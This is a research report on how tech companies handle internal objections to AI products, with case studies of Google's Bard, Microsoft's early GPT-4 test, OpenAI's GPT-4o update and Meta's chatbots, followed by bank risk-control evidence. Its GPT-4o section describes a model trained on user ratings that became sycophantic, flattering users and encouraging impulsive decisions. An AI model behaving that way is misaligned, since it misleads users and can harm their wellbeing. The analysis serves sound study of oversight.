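| New emotion labels (Google, 2020–21) | Undisclosed | Senior council, then a cloud committee | Block on new features | Still only the original four emotions |
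| General face recognition (Google, 2018) | Undisclosed | Google's AI review process | Decision not to sell the service | Google still stood by it in 2021 |
| Face recognition (IBM, 2020) | Undisclosed | Ethics board refused one client; the company then left the business | One refusal, then a general exit | Government contract reported in 2023 |
| Voice copying (Microsoft, 2021) | Undisclosed | Review panel, after consulting the president | Approval with restrictions | Restrictions still in place in 2023 |
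| Face recognition on body cameras (Axon, 2019) | Subscription revenue | Chief executive, on a board's advice | Refusal "at this time" | Field trial from December 2025 |
| Taser drone (Axon, 2022) | Undisclosed | Chief executive, after resignations | Pause | No reported launch, but a growing drone business |

Motorola's abstention, Microsoft's veto of live face recognition for a California police department, and the smaller refusals at Google and Axon bring the total to about a dozen decisions. Half of them concern face recognition, and most date from 2018 to 2022, when public criticism of that technology peaked. They are also mostly decisions that companies were willing to discuss.

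This group is too small for a statistical test. Suppose four of seven refusals covered a whole class of deals, and exactly those four lasted. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 35, and the real pattern is much less clear.

Refusing a whole class of deals seems to work better day to day. Google's committee no longer had to argue about each lender, and nobody could present a later proposal as a special case. But broad refusals don't always last. Google's bar on credit deals and IBM's exit from face recognition were both broad, yet both companies later earned money from closely related work that the wording didn't cover. Axon's refusal covered every body camera it sold and still ended in a field trial. Google's block on new emotions has held up better, perhaps because it covers a specific feature that anyone can check the product for.

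The cost of a refusal explains the record somewhat better. Refusals that gave up little revenue, such as the one covering the 13 emotions, have mostly lasted. Credit scoring and police face recognition were worth more, and the refusals to sell them have come under more strain. But the cost of a refusal changes. Axon gave up very little in 2019, when the technology was poor, and would give up more each year as it improved. A refusal based on poor accuracy becomes expensive at about the same time as its reason disappears. If Axon had objected to constant surveillance itself, better accuracy would not have weakened its argument.

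None of these companies refused because the law already banned the use, so the cases offer only indirect evidence about the effect of legal backing. The best evidence is where Axon held its trial. The European Union bans police from scanning faces in public in real time, except for serious crimes such as kidnapping or terrorism. Smith wrote that Axon was starting outside the United States, in places where the use of face recognition was already growing. Edmonton police submitted a privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial and maintained that they didn't need approval. Alberta's privacy commissioner disagreed and told CBC that there was "no exception in the act for pilots", Biometric Update reported, but the trial went ahead. A ban would have been much harder to get around than a requirement to file a privacy assessment.

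Law can also end a refusal. Microsoft told the California police department that its request was "premature" and said society needed laws on face recognition. Bill Foster, a US congressman, told Reuters in 2021 that technology firms might stay out of some sensitive areas "until there are clear rules of road". A company that is waiting for rules can enter the market once they are in place, even if they are weak. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows credit scoring if companies meet certain requirements, so a company that had refused to sell it could cite compliance as a reason to start.

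## When have executives gone ahead over internal objections?

Axon's chief executive announced armed drones for schools after his ethics board had voted against a much smaller pilot, and he stopped only when most of the board resigned. Executives at Google, OpenAI and Meta have gone further and released products that their staff had doubts about. The evidence ranges from a company's admission to the accounts of anonymous employees. In some of these cases, nobody assigned to review the product had formally objected, so the decision was not strictly an override.

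### Google's Bard chatbot

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, three people who knew about the process told The New York Times for a 2023 article. Communications Today also ran the article, as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red".

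Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met with the Advanced Technology Review Council, which had held back new emotion-reading services in 2020. Jen Gennai, who ran the group that checked products against Google's AI principles, attended the meeting and described it to her staff. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she said Walker told the executives that AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns, and added, "Let's get in line." The recording is good evidence of what Gennai told her team, but her account of Walker's words is second-hand.

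Gennai also prepared her staff for lower standards. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and she said that child safety still had to reach 100%, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. This account comes from *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg article based on interviews with 18 current and former workers and on internal documents.

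Employees who tried Bard before its launch found serious errors. Screenshots show that one employee called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly have caused a crash, and a third that its scuba advice could kill. In February 2023, an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team formally recommended blocking the launch, according to two people familiar with the process. The same two people told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said that she overruled the reviewers. All the sources are anonymous and some may have spoken to both outlets, so the two articles don't necessarily confirm each other.

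Gennai disputed this account. She told the Times that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added more risks to the document. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, the reviewers weren't supposed to give a view on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, since she had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

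The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Gennai told the Times that the reviewers had no right to recommend blocking Bard, but she didn't deny that they did so. If she is right, Google had removed its reviewers' power to object by calling the product an experiment, and the senior leaders may never have learned that two specialists wanted to stop it. In that case, they would have read a longer list of risks without the reviewers' conclusion.

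Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. For *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, Liedtke (2023) tried it for several hours that week and found that it answered some questions well and made mistakes on others. The reviewers were therefore right that it was unreliable. It is harder to say whether it was dangerous, because neither article reported that it had hurt anyone. Some Google employees told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

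Microsoft ethicists and other employees had raised similar objections about ten months before the dispute over Bard. They warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023. The next month Sam Schillace, a technology executive, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about problems that Microsoft could fix later. He thought that a few weeks sometimes separated the long-term winner from everyone else. Natasha Crampton, who led responsible AI at Microsoft, replied that six years of work on AI ethics had allowed the company to move quickly and thoughtfully.

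### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India without asking the board first. The test included answers from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, made the test public in an interview with Roose (2024) for The New York Times. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing Bing more widely. Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in the Indian tests. After the article appeared, its spokesman Frank Shaw confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight" with the early model, and that the safety board had approved the tests only afterwards.

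This evidence is stronger than that about Bard, because a named witness made the claim and the company accused of skipping the review confirmed it. A second former employee, Rosie Campbell, described the episode under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she objected to the precedent, though she didn't think the model itself was a huge risk, because OpenAI would need safety processes that people reliably followed once its models became more powerful.

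In India, the safety board had no chance to object, so strictly speaking nobody overruled it. Skipping a review is arguably worse than overriding one, because an executive who overrules reviewers at least knows what they think, and the reviewers have an objection they can take to someone else. The board's later approval did little to repair this, since the test had already been run on users.

The episode also damaged trust between OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman. TechCrunch lists it among the warning signs that led the board to dismiss him in 2023. Altman reportedly hadn't told the directors about the test, although OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that the board had little confidence that it was getting the information it needed to make decisions.

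Mira Murati testified under oath about what seems to be a separate incident, from when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Dupré (2026) reported for Futurism. This is one witness's account of a private conversation. The jury later rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not decide whether Murati's account was accurate.

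### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing people ahead of being honest or useful. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health.

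OpenAI explained the launch a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Part of the cause was how it trained the update. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

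A seemingly modest change in the weight given to user ratings can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 10. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.4. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.8. The two answers tie when ratings count for about 29%.

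OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks:

- Automated tests measured its abilities in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, focused mostly on malicious users and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
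- A small number of users got the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. They seemed to like it.

None of the tests that decided launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The only warning came from the vibe checks, in which some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly mentioned sycophancy.

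OpenAI launched an update that had tested well even though a few people had a bad impression of it. It cited the positive signals from users, and later called the launch "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting the automated tests and A/B tests ahead of the vibe checks.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then checked it partly with the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on that test. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, since their impressions hadn't shaped the training in the same way.

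Some more invented numbers show how much this matters. Say 1 update in 20 has a serious behavioural problem, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 10% of the good ones. Once they report unease, the chance of a serious problem rises from 5% to 24%. Good A/B results should then reassure the company only to the extent that bad updates would fail the test:

| Share of good updates that pass the A/B test | Share of bad updates that pass | Chance of a serious problem after unease and a pass |
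|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 20% | 6% |

OpenAI was probably closer to the first row, but its managers may have reasoned as if it were in the second, where the numbers would have outweighed the testers' objections.

After releasing the update, OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, the company admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

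OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and problems with a model's personality, as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

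The rule on qualitative signals is the most important change, because it would have allowed OpenAI to stop this update. However, it doesn't specify who can invoke it or how much doubt is enough. If one tester out of ten feels uneasy, a manager with a launch date can still decide that the signal is too weak. A firmer rule might let any two testers delay a launch for a week while staff investigate.

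OpenAI's account is strong but incomplete evidence. Companies rarely admit to making the wrong decision, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent testers whom it had ignored. But it wrote "we" throughout, so outsiders don't know who decided, how many testers had doubts, or whether any of them asked for a delay. If none did, this was a mild override at most, and the problem was that the testers had no formal way to turn a vague worry into an objection.

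### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Meta's case involves two easily confused decisions. Its reviewers approved a written rule, while its safety staff opposed a choice by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

In August 2025, Horwitz reported for Reuters that an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, calling them an error. But Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that Meta had used the standards internally and had not revised them until Reuters asked.

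According to Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, so nobody overrode the reviewers in this case. Requiring more approvals would not have helped, because the people who were supposed to object had agreed.

In January 2026, a New Mexico court made public internal messages that the state's attorney general had obtained for a child safety lawsuit. According to Reuters, the messages indicate that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions.

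In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic AI characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, wanted to block adults from making such characters because "it sexualizes minors". The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quoted both messages and drew on The Guardian's reporting. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?", according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis.

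Zuckerberg's reasons are less certain because he wrote none of the published messages. According to a summary from February 2024, he thought the companions should be less restricted than the safety teams proposed, on a principle of "choice and non-censorship", though Meta should still block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* describes the summary and its limits as evidence. In another exchange, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would let parents turn the chatbots off. The leaders of Meta's generative AI group refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

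Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". The warning is fair, because one side in a lawsuit chose this evidence, and other messages could show that Zuckerberg accepted most of what the safety teams wanted. Still, it's hard to think of context that would negate Sinha's and Davis's objections, and what they feared seems to have happened. The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters.

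New Mexico won its jury trial against Meta under consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The case covered Facebook and Instagram broadly, so the verdict isn't a finding about the chatbot decision. Fortune (2026) reports that the state also requested a court-appointed monitor, paid for by Meta for at least five years, who could investigate internal systems and receive confidential reports from employees. The monitor would give Meta's safety staff a way to raise future objections with someone Zuckerberg doesn't employ. Meta called the state's demands misguided and said they infringed on parents' rights and free expression.

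### OpenAI's plan for adult content

OpenAI also planned to allow sexual content, but for adults, and the objectors there seem to have had more success. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would permit erotica for verified adults from December. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a product policy executive and some of the company's outside advisers on well-being had opposed the plan, partly because they doubted OpenAI could keep the material away from children. OpenAI dismissed the executive and said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

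The company missed its December date, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. Outsiders can't tell how much the objections contributed, because a child-safety problem and a commercial one can cause the same delay, and investors had their own reasons to dislike the idea.

### What the decisions have in common

| Decision | Objection | Reason for going ahead | Best evidence |
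|---|---|---|---|
| Google launches Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers advised blocking it | Competition from ChatGPT; only a limited experiment | Anonymous sources, partly confirmed by Gennai |
| Microsoft tests early GPT-4 in India, 2022 | None, because nobody asked the safety board | None given | Microsoft's confirmation and sworn testimony |
| OpenAI updates GPT-4o, 2025 | Some testers felt that its behaviour was off | Good test results and user ratings | OpenAI's own account |
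| Meta opens AI companions to minors, 2024 | Safety and policy leaders warned of sexual use | "Choice and non-censorship" | Internal messages chosen by the state |

In most of these cases, the objectors were relying on judgement, while the people who wanted to go ahead could point to something more concrete. At OpenAI they had good test results, and at Google they had a rival with an estimated 100 million monthly users. A reviewer who says that a chatbot "could cause harm" can't say how many people it will hurt or when, but a product manager can show how a month's delay would affect the schedule. Meta is a partial exception, because its safety staff were arguing against a principle rather than a number.

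Only Google and Microsoft, in early 2023, gave a rival's launch as their reason for going ahead. The argument is powerful because nobody inside the company can answer it. Even if reviewers persuaded Google's executives that Bard was unsafe, they couldn't make OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT. Executives used a version of the same argument when they told OpenAI's staff that tests had to move quickly, despite warnings about security.

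Google is the clearest case of reviewers depending on the people they review. The two reviewers worked for Gennai, who had just heard that the whole company had to comply. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that ethics staff "were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready", and so slowed down the process. Another former employee said that managers discouraged work on fairness so much that it hurt a performance review. At Meta, the safety staff ultimately answered to Zuckerberg, so they could appeal above him only to the board.

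Google could have fixed part of this with a small change: sending reviewers' reports unedited to the senior leaders who made the final decision, with the manager's comments attached separately. Gennai could still have corrected mistakes and argued for a launch, but the leaders would have known that two of her staff disagreed.

### When is an override right?

Executives are sometimes right to overrule their reviewers. In 2019 OpenAI considered its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full. Two students reproduced its performance a few months later, and the model is weak compared with those anyone can now download, as The Decoder noted. OpenAI's caution may have been reasonable given what it knew, but an executive who overruled it would probably have done little harm.

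Executives have also been criticized for ignoring internal warnings that favored going ahead. Hummel, in *The Dangers Of Google's A.I. Caution*, argued that Google's executives fell far behind because they ignored two of their own researchers, who had told them that chatbots were the future. Some Google employees believed that the public should get new technology early because feedback would improve it faster. Before the code red, engineers sometimes struggled to access even the company's own best models. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, saw "some positive changes" from the pressure.

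Reviewers can also be too quick to refuse, because people will blame them for approving a harmful product but few will notice if they block a useful one. If a chatbot would help a million people understand a medical letter, delaying it by six months also harms the people who needed it during that time.

As a rough test, a company should delay a launch if the chance of a serious problem, multiplied by the harm it would do and the share of that harm the delay would prevent, is greater than the harm from the delay itself. Suppose a bad update would do ten times as much damage as a week's wait, and a week of extra testing would prevent half of it. The company should wait if the chance of a problem is above 20%. In the GPT-4o illustration, that means waiting at 21% and launching at 6%. If the damage were instead a thousand times that of a week's wait, the threshold would fall to 0.2%. Executives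 therefore have much more room to overrule doubts about a chatbot's tone than doubts about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

This calculation leaves out who bears the harm. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in a day, and that is a good argument for trying changes a company can reverse. But a user who stopped taking a medicine or left a job that weekend because ChatGPT had encouraged it couldn't undo the consequences as easily. Zuckerberg's appeal to choice has a similar weakness, because it is a better argument for adults than for 14-year-olds, and Meta's leaders had also refused to let parents choose.

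Whatever the outcome, overruling reviewers is easier to defend if the executive has read the original objection, answers it in writing, limits the launch, and decides in advance what result would end it. Google limited Bard's launch, and Gennai says that senior leaders saw the risks, though perhaps not the recommendation. OpenAI had no written criteria for ending the GPT-4o launch but monitored it closely enough to end it anyway. Microsoft's test in India may have been the least dangerous of these decisions, but it is one of the hardest to defend because the people who were supposed to review the model found out from reports that it was behaving strangely.

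## What does the experience of banks show about internal vetoes?

Most of what outsiders know about overrides at AI companies comes from leaks, lawsuits and anonymous employees. The evidence from banks is better. Banks have given risk staff formal powers over profitable business for decades, and after some of the largest losses, supervisors or outside lawyers read the internal records and questioned the people involved. Banks also disclose enough about how they organise risk management for economists to compare dozens of them.

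A bank's chief risk officer heads the staff who set limits for traders and lenders, check whether the business keeps to them, and can refuse to approve a large exposure. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that 40% of the large American banks they studied had a chief risk officer in 1994, and that all of them did by 2008. Having the post therefore can't explain why some of these banks coped with the financial crisis much better than others.

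A bank's risk staff mainly protect the bank's own money. They usually object that a position is too big or that a client has put up too little collateral, and they might approve the same deal at half the size. Most of their refusals enforce risk limits, and few enforce absolute bans.

### Firms that cut back before the crisis

In November 2007, supervisors from five countries questioned senior managers at eleven of the world's largest banks and securities firms. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compares the firms that had lost heavily with those that had not. The losses came mainly from American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. Firms had bundled these and other debts into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices. They often kept the "super-senior" slice,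 which would be the last to lose money, and treated it as almost perfectly safe.

At some firms, managers raised these risks with the chief executive and chief risk officer as early as the summer of 2006. That gave those firms up to a year to sell or hedge their holdings while it was still cheap. At others, senior managers didn't discuss the problem until 2007, when it was becoming too late.

A few firms stayed out of CDO "warehousing" altogether. In this business, a bank holds the debts until it can sell the finished bundle, and these firms thought the cash they might suddenly need outweighed the likely profit. Several also cut back on arranging loans to heavily indebted companies when they saw lending standards fall. These decisions were the closest the banks in the review came to ruling out a product, and they meant giving up fees that competitors were still earning.

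The supervisors' most useful finding for AI companies is that risk staff seemed independent in both groups of firms, but at the firms that avoided large losses they also had authority and talked regularly with the heads of the businesses. At the firms that did worse, those conversations were rarer, and layers of management delayed or distorted bad news on its way up. Some of these firms let their businesses exceed balance sheet limits freely. Many had been under pressure to expand quickly or to defend a leading market position, much as Google was when it launched Bard.

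The comparison has weaknesses, which the Senior Supervisors Group partly acknowledged. The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged which were well managed. They covered only eleven firms, did not say which firm did what, and stopped at the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis. Stulz (2022), in *Risk Management Failures*, also warns against treating every large loss as a failure of risk management. A bet with a 90% chance of making $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $300 million is worth $60 million on average. A bank that can afford the loss may be right to take the bet, even though it will look like a mistake one time in ten. By the same logic, some of the firms that cut back in 2006 may have been lucky.

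Goldman Sachs is the best-known example of a firm that cut back. In December 2006, after its mortgage business had lost money for several days in a row, chief financial officer David Viniar called a meeting of traders and risk managers. They decided, without a veto from any single reviewer, to reduce the firm's exposure to mortgages, and Goldman later profited when mortgage securities collapsed. Viniar had enough authority to make the traders listen, and everyone in the room had the same evidence from the daily losses.

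But Goldman kept selling mortgage products to clients in 2007. In 2010 it paid $550 million to settle charges that it had misled investors in one of them. Goldman's risk managers had done their job, which was to protect Goldman. An AI company that copied them exactly would protect itself well but might do little for anyone else.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It made large bets on a small number of shares, mostly with money from banks. When those shares fell in March 2021, Archegos couldn't pay what it owed. The banks lost about $10 billion, just over half of it at Credit Suisse, as Hetzner (2021) reported.

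Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul Weiss to investigate. The firm conducted more than 80 interviews and collected more than 10 million documents and other records. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) is therefore much more detailed than any public account of a disputed decision at an AI company.

On paper, the bank had the right structure. The business that served hedge funds had its own risk unit, which decided how much collateral, or margin, each client had to put up. A credit risk department independent of that business rated Archegos and set limits on how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted.

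Credit Suisse had early reasons to be cautious about Archegos. In 2012 Hwang's firm, then called Tiger Asia, settled allegations of insider trading and pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The bank didn't review the client's effect on its reputation until 2015, and did so only because compliance staff kept pressing for it. The business side argued that Archegos had performed well and described its past offences as isolated. No other reviewer objected. A second review, in 2018, reused some of the same documents, and the bank imposed no conditions after either one.

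The most expensive decision came in 2019. Archegos pointed out that another bank asked for less margin, and Credit Suisse agreed to cut its standard margin rate on Archegos's swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. In these swaps, Archegos gained or lost money as share prices moved, without owning the shares. After the cut, $20 million of margin supported about $267 million of bets, up from $100 million.

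The margin also stayed fixed in dollars for the life of a swap, which was about two years on average. If a $100 million position doubled in value, the original $7.5 million covered only 3.75% of it. Assuming Archegos had already withdrawn its gains, the bank could lose money if the shares fell by more than that before it could sell them.

Credit Suisse's contract with Archegos let the bank demand more margin whenever Archegos's holding in a share grew too large relative to the share's daily trading volume. This was a good limit by the standards of most AI companies, because it had a measurable trigger and gave the bank a legal right to act. Archegos regularly passed the threshold, but the business side never used the right. Paul Weiss concluded that it had apparently never intended to, because it was afraid of alienating the client.

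The bank was just as lenient with an earlier condition. In 2017 it had dropped a margin requirement on the understanding that no more than 75% of Archegos's combined portfolio would be bets in the same direction. Each time Archegos went over 75%, the bank gave it a grace period, sometimes as long as five months. Archegos generally came back under the threshold, which probably made the next grace period easier to grant.

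The independent risk staff didn't make up for this. In November 2019, after poor results had cut Archegos's net assets by 40%, the credit risk department recommended keeping its rating unchanged and more than doubling one of its main limits. In February 2020, the head of the risk unit inside the business died unexpectedly. The successor had spent several years dealing with Archegos in a sales and marketing role, where the job was to keep it happy. The successor now became its main contact and had to ask it for more money.

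A committee that oversaw the bank's exposure to its trading partners discussed Archegos in September 2020, but the breaches continued. It discussed Archegos again in March 2021, and nothing changed then either. Nobody raised the matter above the committee in time, and according to Hetzner, senior management didn't know how much the bank could lose until Archegos collapsed.

Paul Weiss found no fraud or bad intentions at Credit Suisse. It also found that the bank's risk systems had flagged large and persistent breaches, and that some employees had raised concerns. Unlike at Meta and Google, no executive had to overrule a reviewer, because the people who could have enforced the limits kept giving the client more time.

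In another case, Credit Suisse's senior managers did overrule a risk manager who had advised against a loan. In autumn 2020 the bank lent about $140 million to Greensill Capital, a firm that financed companies' bills. Greensill collapsed in March 2021, the same month as Archegos, and Credit Suisse had to freeze funds holding about $10 billion of Greensill-linked assets. Those funds had given the bank a reason to keep Greensill in business whether or not the loan was sound. Less is known about how the managers reasoned, because Credit Suisse did not publish its own report on Greensill.

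### Do banks with stronger risk staff take less risk?

Individual cases can't show whether strong risk staff usually help, because investigators mostly study disasters. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to answer the question with data on 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored each bank on six measures:

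- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the chief risk officer's pay, excluding shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

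They combined the six measures into one index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they did not have to decide for themselves whether, say, pay mattered more than meetings.

They then measured each bank's tail risk, its average share price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average across banks was 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average bank and one stronger than five banks in six, had tail risk 5.4% lower the following year. When they compared each bank only with itself over time, the reduction was 13.2%. For a bank worth $10 billion, the average loss on one of its 12 or 13 worst days would fall from $470 million to about $445 million by the first estimate, or $408 million by the second. That reduction is useful but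 wouldn't by itself save a bank from a crisis.

Cautious banks might both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk managers, in which case the managers would deserve no credit for the lower risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time solves this problem only if the bank's attitude to risk stays the same. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for a change in risk management that a bank's own attitude hadn't caused. Between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a change in American banking law, most banks strengthened their risk management. They used the average change at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's risk management index in later years. Banks with a higher predicted index had lower tail risk.

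This helps but doesn't settle the matter, because banks of similar size often do similar business, so changes at a bank's peers may reflect risks they all share. The prediction was also rather weak for the full run of years, scoring 9.2 on a test for which researchers usually want at least 10. Another method, which allowed for the effect of past losses on current risk management, gave the same result. Ellul and Yerramilli thought both explanations probably played a part.

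Several of their other results were null:

- Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled more fully for size.
- Stronger risk management went with higher share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in normal years.
- Neither the chief risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of board oversight, taken alone, had a significant link with tail risk when the researchers compared each bank with itself.

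The second result helps explain why vetoes are hard to defend. A chief risk officer who asks for more power in a good year can't point to any reward from investors, and the benefit may not appear for a decade. Banks didn't seem to learn much from bad years either. Those with the worst tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than others over the next 11 years, and they didn't strengthen it any faster.

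The index also relies on incomplete pay data. American companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was among them in only about a fifth of cases. The researchers had to estimate pay for most of the rest. They argue that this makes their results more cautious, since the true pay was probably lower than the estimates. More importantly, the index measures status rather than refusals, so a bank could score well because it paid its chief risk officer generously and held many meetings, even if nobody had blocked a deal in years.

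In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied a sample of up to 372 American banks and found that those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board performed better in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. A plausible reason is that a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive has to persuade the person who may want the deal, while one who reports to the board can take an objection straight to the board. But banks chose their own reporting lines, and a board that wants to hear from its risk officer may be more careful in other ways too. The study also concerns a crisis, when caution was most likely to help.

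A later study, *Risk governance*, examined what American banks did after regulators raised their expectations. Banks whose boards adopted risk appetite practices performed significantly better, and the practices were also closely linked to tail risk. Regulators partly determined the timing of the change, but banks still chose how seriously to take it, so well-run banks may have been the quickest to adopt the practices.

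None of these studies observed an actual veto. Together they make it likely that risk staff with more status and better access to the board reduce large losses somewhat, but they provide much less evidence about whether a formal right to block deals adds anything.

### Why an independent risk manager can still fail

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, in *Financial Risk Management*, used a simple model to work out when a veto stops restraining a trader. The trader chooses between two assets, and a risk manager approves or rejects the choice. Each asset makes money in one of two equally likely situations and loses money in the other. Both assets are worth the same on average, but the risky one has bigger gains and losses. The trader gets a bonus for gains and pays nothing for losses, so the trader prefers the risky asset.

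Before choosing, everyone sees a signal about which situation is coming, and it is correct with probability *p*. The risk manager then learns how much of the bank's scarce capital the trade would tie up, and approves if the expected reward is greater than that cost. When the signal favours the safer asset, the trader chooses it only if

*p* × *F*(*p* × *h*₂) × *g*₂ > (1 − *p*) × *F*((1 − *p*) × *h*₁) × *g*₁

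Here *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the trader's bonuses if the risky or the safer asset succeeds, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the risk manager's rewards, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that the cost is below *x*. Each side is the chance of success times the chance of approval times the bonus.

Suppose the signal favors the safer asset and is right 70% of the time, the risk manager's reward is 0.8 whichever asset succeeds, and the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The risk manager then approves the safer asset 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8) and the risky one 24% of the time (0.3 × 0.8). The trader can expect 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.392 of the safer bonus or 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072 of the risky one, and so chooses the safer asset unless the risky bonus is more than about 5.4 times as large. Without a risk manager, that threshold would be about 2.3 times.

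The same calculation shows how the veto loses its force, and one way to strengthen it:

| Arrangement | How many times larger the risky bonus must be to tempt the trader |
|---|---|
| No risk manager | 2.3 |
| Risk manager with the same reward for either asset | 5.4 |
| Risk manager whose reward doubles if the risky asset succeeds | 2.7 |
| Trader can make side payments to the risk manager | 3.4 |
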